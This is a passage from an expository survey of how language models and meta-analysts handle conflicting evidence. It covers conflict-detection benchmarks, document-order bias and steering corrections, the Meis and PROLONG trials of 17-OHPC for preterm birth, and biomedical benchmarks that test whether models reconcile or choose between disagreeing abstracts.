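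GPT-4.1's grouping was also better than its average score makes it look. A grouping scores 0 if it breaks a rule, for example by leaving out a page or putting it in two groups, and GPT-4.1 broke a rule in about 24% of cases. Its average over the remaining cases works out to about 0.61, so these errors account for well over half of the gap between its score and people's. They seem to be the main obstacle for GPT-4.1's grouping, although Yuan and colleagues don't consider such errors the main obstacle.

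Models were better at grouping pages that clearly contradicted each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 on those questions and 0.40 on the others, where the answers differed more subtly. The share of answers GPT-4.1 found fell from 0.48 on questions with two answers to 0.32 on questions with four, even though the prompt gave the number of answers, which a model in ordinary use would also have to work out.

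ConfRAG leaves out pages that support several conflicting answers. This makes the marking cleaner, but it may remove some of the most useful evidence. A page that recommends milk to some people with colds but not to others is what a model would need to reconcile the other pages.

### Replies that leave out the other side

A reply that is well supported by one page can still mislead if it omits another page that contradicts it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, gave models pairs of conflicting passages and had them reason before answering. Claude 3 Sonnet sided with one passage without giving a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time. Models sometimes invented an explanation to reconcile the two passages. They were much more likely to settle the conflict from memory when they already had an answer of their own.

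Models may sometimes fail to mention a conflict because they don't detect it. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether two short passages conflicted, it caught about two-thirds of the conflicts and was rarely wrong when it reported one. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually tell from the internal activity of two newer models whether the evidence conflicted, so models might detect more conflicts than they mention. But the researchers made the consistent prompts by removing the conflicting evidence, so the classifier may have relied partly on prompt length.

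Models also failed to mention conflicts in WikiContradict, a set of 253 questions that Hou and colleagues (2024) based on passages Wikipedia editors had tagged as contradictory. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often ignored these conflicts and gave overconfident answers. Older measures of factual accuracy don't penalise this, because they treat a claim as supported if any document supports it.

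ConflictScore instead compares each claim with each document. A model splits the reply into short claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. For a claim with $n_+$ supporting and $n_-$ contradicting documents, the measure has two versions:

$$\text{Count}=\text{share of claims with } n_+>0 \text{ and } n_->0$$

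$$\text{Ratio}=\text{average of }\frac{n_-}{n_++n_-}\text{ over the claims}$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Suppose someone asks whether everybody should get vaccinated, and two documents support this while two describe exceptions, such as severe allergies. A reply of "yes, everyone" is a conflicting claim with a ratio of 0.5. A reply that recommends vaccination for most people and mentions the exceptions scores 0, because each document supports part of it.

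ConflictScore rewards a reply for acknowledging the other side, whether the reply resolves the conflict or only hedges. In the example of the museum with late hours on Thursdays, three pages support the reply "it closes at 5 pm" and one contradicts it, for a ratio of 0.25. The correct reply, "it closes at 8 pm tonight", would probably get 0.75. A reply that explains the Thursday hours could score 0, but so could "some pages give 5 pm and others 8 pm".

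The labelling works well. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash to detect conflicts in 2,293 examples from earlier datasets, the method agreed with the existing labels 93% of the time. The researchers examined 50 of the disagreements and attributed 28 to mistakes in the existing labels.

Three models then wrote short reports on 100 disputed topics from ConflictingQA. With no special instructions, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports had documents both for and against them. Brief advice to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered this to 50.4%, and detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the brief advice lowered the figure from 53.9% to 52.0%, but the detailed rules raised it to 55.8%.

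These results look much worse than those in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, where a prompt doubled Gemini's score on disputed questions. The difference may come from the measure used here, ConflictScore. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, ConflictScore can split this into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicting, even though the whole report is balanced. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect this happened with the detailed rules.

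ConflictScore was more useful as feedback. The researchers had models use search results to answer two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then told each model where its reply conflicted with the documents and let it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0%, but reached only 86.8% when it was just told to pay attention to the evidence. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

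In one case, the feedback led a model to find the missing condition. Asked for the biggest university "in the country", it first chose the University of Phoenix. When told of the conflict, it identified that the documents counted students differently and switched to the correct option, that the answer depends on the country. In another case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages claimed that chewing was illegal too.

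### Which document comes first

The order of the documents can also determine which side a reply leaves out. Yang and colleagues measured how much each piece of evidence contributed to a reply by using a small separate model to calculate how likely the reply's wording was given each possible subset of the evidence. A piece's contribution is how much its presence raises that likelihood, averaged over the subsets.

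All seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned toward earlier evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about shared names, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69% of the total contribution to its replies. These questions came with about three pieces each, so an equal share would have been roughly a third. On questions with several political or social viewpoints, the first piece contributed 35%, compared with an equal share of a little over a fifth. Shuffling the evidence did not remove the first piece's advantage, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that models respond to its position and not its content.

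They tried to correct this by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a network's internal activity while it writes. First they recorded the activity when the model had read all the evidence together, and averaged it over sample questions to get $\bar c$. Then they recorded the activity for each piece alone and averaged those to get $\bar\mu$. If a model gave every piece equal weight, they reasoned, $\bar c$ should be close to $\bar\mu$. In practice it leaned toward the first piece. The correction points from one average to the other:

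$$u=\frac{\bar\mu-\bar c}{\|\bar\mu-\bar c\|}$$

Adding $u$ to the model's activity at each step of writing pushes it back toward giving the pieces equal weight, and doesn't require retraining or knowing the correct answers. The table compares this with an earlier steering method that makes a model rely more on its context in general. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how unevenly the pieces contributed on questions about shared names, from 0 (equally) to 100 (all from one piece).

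| Model | Dates | False evidence | Competing reasoning | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| With steering toward context | 34.7 | 31.8 | 34.2 | 35.7 |
| With steering toward equal weight | 38.7 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.2 | 51.8 | 35.7 | 39.8 |
| With steering toward context | 65.5 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 33.4 |
| With steering toward equal weight | 64.1 | 56.0 | 45.7 | 28.8 |

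Steering toward equal weight clearly helped, but correcting for position may be only part of the reason. On dates, the more general method gave Llama nearly four-fifths as much improvement without targeting position. A prompt with all the evidence is also longer than a prompt with one piece, so the correction may change how the model handles long prompts as well as how it treats the first document. Steering works only on models whose internal activity a developer can access and change.

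Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Several models asked which cabinet held the binder favored the later text, and Kawada and Kellis found that the later of two messages had more influence. The task may explain some of this. A summary can easily begin with the first document and give it the most space, whereas a model that must name one cabinet may rely on what it read last. But other models in the binder study favored the earlier text, so the direction also depends on the model. Putting the best document first or last could therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's. It is safer to run the same question with the documents in both orders, as Wan and colleagues did, and treat an answer that changes as unsettled.

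When people share a name, preferring the first document is partly justified. A search engine probably puts the best-known Michael Jordan at the top, and most users mean him. The preference does the most harm when the reply also doesn't say which person it is about, because a user who meant the professor cannot tell that the date belongs to someone else.

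## Two trials of one drug with opposite results

Reports of randomised trials give more information than most web pages, including who took part, what treatment they had and how much chance could have affected the result. Statisticians can use this information to test explanations for why two trials disagree, but they may still not find one that fits the data, as happened with a drug for preventing preterm birth.

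Women who have had a spontaneous preterm birth (one before 37 weeks of pregnancy) are at high risk of another. *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* (2003) reported a trial of 17-OHPC, a synthetic hormone similar to progesterone, in American women with this history. Researchers call it the Meis trial, after the paper's first author. Weekly injections cut repeat preterm births by 18.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the organisers stopped the trial early because the benefit looked so large. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug, under the name Makena, on condition that its maker ran a second trial.

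The second trial, PROLONG, used the same treatment and almost the same entry rules in nine countries. In *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) found that the drug did not reduce births before 37 weeks, births before 35 weeks, or serious illness and death among newborns. In the table, the 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

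| | Meis | PROLONG |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Preterm births on the drug | 36.3% | 23.1% |
| Preterm births on placebo | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | −18.6 (−28.2 to −9.2) | +1.2 (−3.0 to +5.3) |
| More than one earlier preterm birth | 32% | 13% |
| Black | 59% | 7% |
| Smoked during pregnancy | 22% | 8% |

At an FDA hearing in October 2022, an advisory committee voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The FDA withdrew its approval on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023).

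### From six results to one average

Moderator analysis first converts every trial's result to an effect size, which puts the results on a common scale. For Meis, the effect size is a difference between two percentages. For outcomes such as symptom scores, it is usually the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Each effect size has a standard error, which indicates how much it would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the effect size.

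Suppose six trials have tested a treatment, and a positive effect means that it helps. Four trials in adults each found +0.40, two trials in children each found −0.20, and every standard error is 0.10. Inverse-variance pooling averages measured effects (not credences, as in the restaurant case) and gives the more precise trials more weight:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

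Here $y_i$ is the effect in trial *i* and $s_i$ is its standard error. All six trials have a weight of 100, so the pooled effect is (4 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.20)/6 = +0.20, with a standard error of 1/√600, or about 0.04. This average is wrong for both children and adults. The estimate is −0.20 for a child, which means harm, and +0.40 for an adult, which is twice the average. The small standard error still makes the benefit look well established, and counting trials also favors the treatment, by four to two.

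The statistic *Q* measures whether the trials differ by more than chance would explain:

$$Q=\sum_i w_i(y_i-\hat\theta)^2=4\times100\times0.2^2+2\times100\times0.4^2=48$$

If all six trials were measuring the same effect, *Q* would average 5, the number of trials minus one (its degrees of freedom), and would exceed 11 only about 5% of the time. A related statistic estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain:

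$$I^2=\frac{Q-\text{df}}{Q}=\frac{48-5}{48}\approx 90\%$$

Very large trials can produce a high *I*² even when their effects differ only trivially, because their results vary so little by chance.

Neither statistic identifies the cause. For that, analysts use meta-regression, which predicts each trial's effect from a feature of the trial. Let *x* be 1 for trials in children and 0 for trials in adults:

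$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+\text{error}$$

The fitted values are $\beta_0$ = 0.40, the effect in adults, and $\beta_1$ = −0.60, the change for children, with a standard error of 0.087. Age accounts for the entire *Q* of 48. (These results are invented, and real trials would also vary a little within each age group.) The estimate for children is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, with an interval from −0.34 to −0.06.

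Analysts who don't know why the trials disagree often use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial around some average. In this example, a common version of the model widens the interval for the average to between −0.05 and +0.45. The wider interval better reflects the disagreement, but the average is still +0.20, so the model hardly helps a doctor treating a child.

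To resolve the conflict, a doctor or a language model has to find a factor that the drug's effect may depend on, show that it explains the opposite results, and determine which result applies to the patient. The last step can fail even when the first two succeed. For example, if the trials in children enrolled nobody over 12, they leave it unclear whether a 16-year-old should get the drug.

### How to tell a moderator from a coincidence

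In a small set of trials, a feature can match the split in results by chance and be mistaken for a moderator. There are 15 ways to choose two trials out of six, so a feature that exactly two trials happen to share has a 1 in 15 chance of marking the two that found harm. A researcher who tries 15 unrelated features of this kind has about a 64% chance of finding at least one perfect match. A moderator is therefore more credible if the researchers named it before they saw the results. Having more trials also reduces the risk. If four trials out of twelve had found harm, a feature shared by exactly four trials would have only a 1 in 495 chance of matching them.

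A real pattern can also have the wrong explanation. If only the two trials in children used a low dose, dose fits the results exactly as well as age does, and no regression on these six trials can separate their effects. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the patients on the drug similar to those on placebo within each trial, but nobody assigned the trials themselves to age groups or doses at random. A trial that enrols both adults and children gives better evidence, because both groups have the same dose, hospitals and staff.

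A moderator is more credible if it has a plausible mechanism, such as children's livers turning the drug into something harmful. But people can usually think of a mechanism once they have seen a pattern, so a mechanism is stronger evidence if it predicts something else that researchers can check, such as a harmful substance in the children's blood.

Often nobody recorded the important moderator. In *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026) examined 58 studies that compared the IQs of children born very early with those of children born at term. The variance between the studies' true effects was 0.11, and regression on the most important recorded features lowered it only to 0.08.

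Moderators found in one set of studies may also fail to appear in another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, describe research on whether infants prefer the high-pitched, sing-song speech that adults use with babies. The infants' age and the test method predicted the strength of the preference in a project with 67 laboratories, but not in 34 earlier published studies. When Li and colleagues tried to forecast the results of new studies, including moderators improved the forecasts only if the recorded moderators explained the variation and the new sites differed on them.

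Meis and PROLONG are the hardest case for meta-regression, because any feature that differs between two trials fits their results perfectly. The women's race, their marital status and the decade of the trial each fit equally well. To choose among these explanations, researchers had to examine data on individual women within each trial.

### Were the women in PROLONG at too low a risk?

For Meis and PROLONG, *Q* is about 14 on 1 degree of freedom, and *I*² is about 93%. If the drug had the same effect in both trials and neither was biased, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 5,000 pairs of trials.

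The leading explanation is that PROLONG enrolled women at lower risk. When it began in 2009, many American doctors were already prescribing the drug. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that doctors prescribed it directly to women with the worst histories, rather than have them risk getting a placebo in the trial. More than 60% of participants came from Russia and Ukraine. On placebo, 21.9% of the women in PROLONG had another preterm birth, compared with 54.9% in Meis.

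A lower starting risk leaves fewer preterm births to prevent, but that can't explain the result by itself. In Meis the drug prevented about a third of preterm births. A third of PROLONG's 21.9% placebo rate is a little over 7 percentage points, but PROLONG's confidence interval extends only to a reduction of 3. The drug would also have to prevent a smaller share of preterm births in lower-risk women, perhaps none.

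Blackwell and colleagues also call PROLONG underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably. They calculate that it needed 3,600 women to detect an effect on births before 35 weeks, given how rare these turned out to be. This objection is fair for births before 35 weeks but less convincing for births before 37 weeks, where the confidence interval already excludes the reduction expected from Meis. One committee member at the hearing said that low power would matter more if the results had leaned toward a benefit.

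If risk changes how well the drug works, higher-risk women should benefit more than lower-risk women within the same trial. The FDA's drug centre looked for such differences in Meis by race and by whether the earlier birth had come before 34 weeks, and found none. In PROLONG, the drug had no demonstrable effect in any of the planned subgroups, which were defined by race, country and the timing of the earlier birth. In particular, the centre's slides report no evidence of an effect in either Black or non-Black women.

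Some differences between the trials would predict a larger benefit in PROLONG than in Meis, the opposite of what the trials found. Xu, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding*, estimated that in Meis the drug reduced preterm births by 12.7 points among Black women and 22.8 points among White women. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the drug should have worked better in PROLONG, where most women were White. The drug also appeared to do less for heavier women in Meis. Women in PROLONG weighed less, so they too should have benefited more.

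Covis, which owned the drug by the time of the hearing, proposed a narrower approval for high-risk women. It had found a subgroup of 87 women in PROLONG who seemed to benefit on a new outcome, the time until delivery, capped at 35 weeks. The company chose both the subgroup and the outcome after seeing the results. It said similar women in Meis benefited too, but when the drug centre repeated one of the company's analyses of high-risk women on the Meis data, it did not get the same result. The centre also objected that the new outcome counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same way as live births.

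The drug may also work differently in women with a short cervix (the lower end of the womb), because they have a higher risk of preterm birth. In PROLONG, 4 of 18 women with a short cervix delivered before 35 weeks on the drug, compared with 4 of 9 on placebo, though elsewhere the paper counts only 18 such women across both groups. The drug appears to halve the risk, but with so few women the difference could easily be chance.

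### Carrying a result over to other patients

Testing one feature at a time may miss an explanation that involves several features. A more general method is to predict what one trial would have found if it had enrolled the other trial's patients.

Suppose a drug reduces preterm births by 20 points in high-risk women and does nothing for other women. A trial in which 90% of the women are at high risk would find a reduction of 18 points, and one in which 5% are at high risk would find a reduction of 1 point. The trials would seem to contradict each other even though they agree about both kinds of women. To carry the first result over to the second population, analysts take the effect for each kind of woman in trial A and average it using the mix of women in trial B:

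$$\text{effect carried over}=\sum_x(\text{effect in A for women of type }x)\times(\text{share of type }x\text{ in B})$$

If the chosen features explain the conflict, this prediction should match what trial B found, and the prediction from B to A should match what trial A found.

Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Clarifying contradictions* with ten features, including race, age, smoking and the number of earlier preterm births, but neither prediction was close to the actual result. The Meis result, carried over to the women in PROLONG, was still a reduction of 18.6 points, but PROLONG had found almost no effect. The PROLONG result, carried over to the women in Meis, was an increase of 5.2 points, but Meis had found a large reduction.

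Virkud and colleagues take this as a sign that the recorded differences are not the cause. Their evidence is weak because the intervals around the predictions are wide, from −55.9 to +8.8 points for the first and from −17.3 to +18.1 for the second. The analysis found no explanation among the ten features, but it does not rule one out.

It also can't account for features that nobody recorded. PROLONG has cervical measurements for 73% of its participants, and fewer than 2% of those women had a short cervix, but Meis has no cervical measurements. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (Xu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses proxies, which are recorded features that should vary with the unrecorded one. In its main analysis, the drug's effect on the length of pregnancy was 1.09 weeks in Meis and 0.10 weeks in PROLONG.

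The explanation seemed to work when the researchers used the number of earlier preterm births and the timing of the last one as proxies. Carrying the PROLONG result over to the women in Meis gave an effect of 0.91 weeks, which closes about four-fifths of the gap, but the interval ran from −1.18 to +2.99 weeks. When they instead used the timing of the last preterm birth and body mass index, the effect was −0.40 weeks. A more sensitive test on this second pair also rejected the idea that similar women had responded alike in both trials (*p* = 0.022, meaning a result this extreme would occur about 2% of the time if they had). This test compares the effects for particular kinds of women, whereas a comparison of averages can miss differences that cancel out.

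Xu and colleagues call the evidence mixed and suspect that both pairs were weak proxies for cervical length. They also tested whether the carried-over effects were equivalent to the observed ones, to within one week, and could not show that they were. Even a positive result would have meant little, because the original effects differed by only 0.99 weeks and so were already within that margin.

### Did the women guess which treatment they had?

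In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. If some of them guess correctly, they may behave differently. For example, a woman who develops swelling after an injection might conclude that she is on the drug and attend more of her appointments. The trial would then measure the effects of the guess along with those of the drug.

This might have happened more often in Meis, where 34% of women reported pain at the injection site, compared with 4% in PROLONG. In Meis, the pain itself was little help in telling who was on the drug, because it was equally common on placebo. But other reactions, such as swelling and itching, affected 23.5% of the women on the drug and 15.4% of those on placebo.

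Neither trial recorded what the women or their doctors guessed. In their December 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues therefore used injection-site reactions as a proxy for what might prompt a guess, and prescriptions of drugs related to preterm birth as a proxy for how doctors might respond to one. They then used these proxies to divide each trial's result into an indirect effect, which works through guessing, and a direct effect, which does not.

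The direct effect was −19.2 points in Meis and +0.1 in PROLONG, and the indirect effect was only about +1 point in each, so guessing explained essentially none of the gap. A separate calculation estimated that if nobody had had a reaction, the effects would have been −18.0 points in Meis and −0.3 in PROLONG.

These results depend on assumptions that the researchers can't fully check. One is that painful reactions don't affect preterm birth in any other way, such as by making women skip injections. The result is also less clear when the outcome is weeks of pregnancy, because the interval for the difference between the direct effects then includes zero. But the interval for the difference between the trials' total effects also includes zero, so the trials conflict less clearly on this outcome.

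### Using the average when no condition is convincing

Meis may have overstated the benefit. Its planners expected 37% of the women on placebo to have another preterm birth, according to the drug centre's FDA briefing, but 55% did. The rate on the drug was 36.3%, about what the planners expected without treatment. By chance, the placebo group also included more women with several earlier preterm births (41% compared with 28%). Adjusting for this and other recorded features reduces the effect only from 18.6 to 17.5 points, but the groups may also have differed in something unrecorded. Virkud and colleagues calculate that a similar imbalance in short cervixes could shrink the apparent one-third reduction in risk to 16%, with an interval that includes no effect. Trials stopped early for a striking benefit also tend to overestimate it.

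If one of the trials is misleading, a search for a moderator is likely to find a false one. The conflict is then substantive, and the evidence from both trials has to be applied to all patients. Inverse-variance pooling gives an average reduction of 2 points (interval: a reduction of 5.8 to an increase of 1.8). A random-effects model gives a reduction of 8 points (interval: a reduction of 28 to an increase of 11). The estimates differ because the first method gives most of the weight to the larger trial, while the second weights the two almost equally. Neither shows a clear benefit. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, which pooled placebo-controlled trials including PROLONG, also found no significant benefit, although an earlier analysis without PROLONG had found a 29% reduction.

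Pooling can be more accurate even for a group that really does respond a little differently. In the six-trial example, an estimate for children from their own two trials has an expected squared error of 1/200. An estimate from all six trials has less chance error, but the trials in adults pull it away from the truth by two-thirds of *d*, the true difference between adults and children. Its expected squared error is

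$$\frac{1}{600}+\left(\frac{2d}{3}\right)^2$$

which is smaller than 1/200 as long as *d* is below about 0.087. That is also the standard error of the difference between adults and children that the six trials measured. Splitting the trials by age therefore pays off only if the true difference is larger than the typical error in measuring it. The measured difference in the example was 0.60, so splitting is clearly right there. For a feature that someone picked out after the event, the true difference may well be close to zero, and splitting would mostly add noise.

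A woman who has had several preterm births may resemble the women in Meis more than those in PROLONG. That is a reason to expect the drug to work for her only if her history changes the drug's effect, and neither trial gives much sign that it does. Several committee members wanted a new trial in high-risk women to settle the question. Blackwell and colleagues had thought another placebo-controlled trial unlikely, especially in the United States, where the drug was widely used. At the hearing, one committee member argued that taking the drug off the market would make such a trial possible, while another expected that women would then hesitate to join.

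## Asking models why studies disagree

The statisticians who tried to reconcile the Meis and PROLONG trials had records on about 2,200 women and still found no convincing explanation. A language model that reads conflicting studies often has only their abstracts. It can suggest a reason for almost any disagreement, and that reason may sound plausible even if it is wrong.

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. From a database of relations extracted from the literature, they picked pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some papers linked positively and others negatively. A model sorted the questions into four evidence states. Two reviewers then checked a sample of 5,000, and a model removed borderline cases.

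| Evidence state | Questions | Example | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | How is interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxLDL affect cytochrome c? | Give the finding that applies under the stated condition |
| Substantive conflict | 780 | What is the relationship between ANP and renin? | Choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings |
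| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect prolactin? (The abstracts cover only the reverse.) | Explain that the abstracts don't answer the question |

The checks removed 40% of the proposed apparent conflicts and 48% of the proposed substantive ones, but only about 4% of the rest. Although some questions failed because of the proposed answer rather than the category, conflicts were clearly harder to label than agreement.

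### One particle, two kinds of cell

OxLDL is oxidised low-density lipoprotein, a chemically damaged form of the particles known as "bad cholesterol". Cytochrome c is a protein that normally stays inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. When it leaks out, it can cause the cell to die.

One abstract reports that oxLDL increases the release of cytochrome c in smooth muscle cells from the human aorta. Another reports that it decreases the release in monocytic cells, which resemble a type of white blood cell. The reviewers accepted that cell type explains the difference, so both findings can be correct. Averaging the two findings might instead suggest that oxLDL does very little.

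As with any two studies, other differences between these experiments could explain the results equally well. The label "apparent conflict" therefore means only that the abstracts mention a condition that could account for the disagreement, even if nobody has tested this by exposing both kinds of cell to the same dose in the same laboratory.

To test recognition, the researchers asked broad questions, such as how oxLDL affects cytochrome c, and had the model name the evidence state. To test answering, they included the condition in the question, asking, for example, how oxLDL affects cytochrome c release in human aortic vascular smooth muscle cells. A second model then compared the reply with the reviewed reference answer.

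For each evidence state, the next table gives the percentage of questions whose state the models recognised, averaged over all eight models, and the range across models in the percentage of answers that agreed with the reference. When the models were answering, the prompt also included the evidence state and instructions for handling it.

| Evidence state | State recognised | Answer agreed with reference |
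|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 80.5 | 83.7 to 96.4 |
| Apparent conflict | 47.8 | 72.5 to 93.0 |
| Substantive conflict | 50.6 | 4.1 to 33.9 |
| Insufficient evidence | 76.7 | 53.0 to 100 |

Once the question named the condition, the models could find the study that matched it and report its result. The four strongest models agreed with the reference on 92% to 93% of the apparent conflicts. Giving the models the evidence state seems to have helped little. In a separate check of whether replies were complete, consistent and supported by the abstracts, the average pass rate on these questions was 85.8% without the state and 87.2% with it.

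The models were much worse at noticing that a condition mattered. On average they recognised fewer than half of the apparent conflicts and called 29.7% of them compatible. This is sometimes a minor mistake, because two findings that hold in different cell types are compatible in the ordinary sense, but it does harm when the reply leaves out the cell type.

The gap between the two abilities is probably smaller for the best models than these averages suggest. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash named the right state for 79% and 78% of all questions, compared with 50% for Gemma-3-27B. But choosing the label "apparent conflict" is easier than explaining the conflict. A model could choose it because it wrongly thought the dose differed, and still get credit. The researchers had each model give a short rationale, but they scored only the label.

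In one experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did no better when it listed each abstract's species, cells, dose, timing and outcome before answering. Its average agreement with the references was 64.9%, compared with 66.4% when it had only the definitions of the four states and the rules for handling them. The model also generated 2.4 times as much text when it made the list. Its thinking mode was off, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could have done by reasoning about the differences between studies.

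### Explaining away a real disagreement

The models also made the opposite mistake. They classified 34.9% of the substantive conflicts as apparent, attributing the disagreement to the study conditions when the reviewers thought those conditions didn't explain it.

ANP, for example, is a heart hormone that lowers blood pressure, and renin is a kidney enzyme that helps raise it. Some studies of rat kidneys and kidney slices report that ANP stimulates renin, while other rat studies report that ANP inhibits it. The instructions warned against attributing the disagreement to the type of experiment without a reason to think the difference in method changes the result.

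The 34.9% doesn't directly count invented moderators, because the reviewers judged whether the abstracts reconciled the findings, and a full article might contain a condition that its abstract leaves out. A model could be right to call such a conflict only apparent if it learned about the article or the biology in training. The rationales weren't scored, so how often this happened is unknown. A model that relies on a condition missing from the abstracts should still label it as outside knowledge or a guess.

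### Is refusing to choose a failure?

On substantive conflicts, the models had to choose one conclusion and report the evidence against it as a limitation. Agreement with the reviewers ranged from 4.10% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 33.85% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, even though the prompt gave the right category and the instruction to choose. In an automated analysis of the 5,376 failed answers, 69.16% stated no preferred conclusion, or about 60% of all replies to these questions. Only 1.49% of the failures came from misreading the evidence.

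Zhang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as an entrenched bias toward hedging. Models do hedge too much if they list both sides when one has much better evidence. But the marking rules count all hedging as failure, and an answer that abstains fails "even if scientifically defensible". The score therefore can't distinguish needless hedging from a reasonable decision to suspend judgment, which Feldman would recommend when neither side has an advantage.

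The researchers partly answer this by keeping only questions on which the reviewers considered one conclusion clearly better supported, and by accepting a cautious preference as a pass. On whether ANP inhibits renin, for example, a model had to say that the abstracts favor inhibition and explain why, but it didn't have to be certain. If the reviewers judged the evidence correctly, a model that only lists the opposing studies leaves out something the user should know.

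So the result depends on how good the reference answers are. A formula nominated them before the reviewers saw them. It gives each original study a strength of about 0.65 and each review about 0.62, with a small bonus for a journal with a high impact factor. Let *z* be the total strength of the abstracts that support an answer minus the total strength of those that oppose it. Leaving out any links between the abstracts themselves, the answer's score is

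$$0.5\pm 0.5\times\frac{z^2}{1+z^2}$$

with a plus sign if *z* is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. An answer with two original studies for it and one against gets about 0.65, while an answer with one for and two against gets about 0.35. The formula therefore comes close to counting papers, although the prompt told the models that the number of studies was not a sufficient reason to prefer a conclusion. The reviewers did check the nominated answers against the abstracts, and they gave priority to evidence such as randomised trials. Still, people who start from a proposed answer may accept it too readily.

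One published example concerns the genetic variant MTHFR 677TT and colorectal cancer. The reference answer links the variant to a higher risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review among the abstracts, and was marked wrong. A meta-analysis normally combines many studies, so Gemini's answer is not clearly a mistake. In 41.86% of its failures, Gemini chose a conclusion that at least one abstract supported but the reviewers did not prefer. It refused to choose in 31.59% of its failures, compared with 89.30% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

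The prompt may also have discouraged choosing by telling the models not to use "quality rankings", which a model could interpret as a ban on preferring a randomised trial to a preliminary study. The researchers reworded the instruction to explicitly allow comparisons of study designs, and tested it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 100 questions. Agreement rose from 6 answers to 9, which could easily be chance. The wording was probably not the main reason this model refused to choose.

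Too little reasoning is another possible explanation. The researchers turned off reasoning in the two Qwen models, set GPT-6.1 Terra's reasoning effort to none and set Gemini's to minimal. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash kept its default reasoning and could use up to 65,536 tokens per reply. It agreed with the reviewers on 13.46% of the substantive conflicts, less often than GPT-6.1 Terra did without reasoning (19.10%). This is some evidence that reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, but the two models differ in many other ways. Testing one model with and without reasoning would be much more informative.

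Pushing the models to choose, with a prompt that gave the category and the rule, raised the share of replies that committed to one position to 20.4%, from 10.0% with a prompt that gave neither. Agreement with the reviewers rose by only 0.9 percentage points. It should have risen much more if the models had known the better answer and been too cautious to give it. Instead, more replies gave unsupported reasons or contradicted themselves. Either the models are poor at weighing studies, or the reviewers' choices are less obvious than the benchmark assumes, or both.

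A second judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, graded a sample that included 144 answers on substantive conflicts. It passed 23.6% of them for agreement with the reference, while the original judge passed 14.6%. Agreement was therefore low under both judges, although the exact rate depends on which judge is used.

### When an outside answer exists

The dispute over references is easier to avoid when research has settled a question. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses 81 questions about treatments, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each of its 920 test cases pairs a question with two documents, one supporting yes and one supporting no, and scientific evidence determines which is right. The models had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't hedge.

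The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no document, with one document and with both.

| Model | No document | Correct one only | Incorrect one only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

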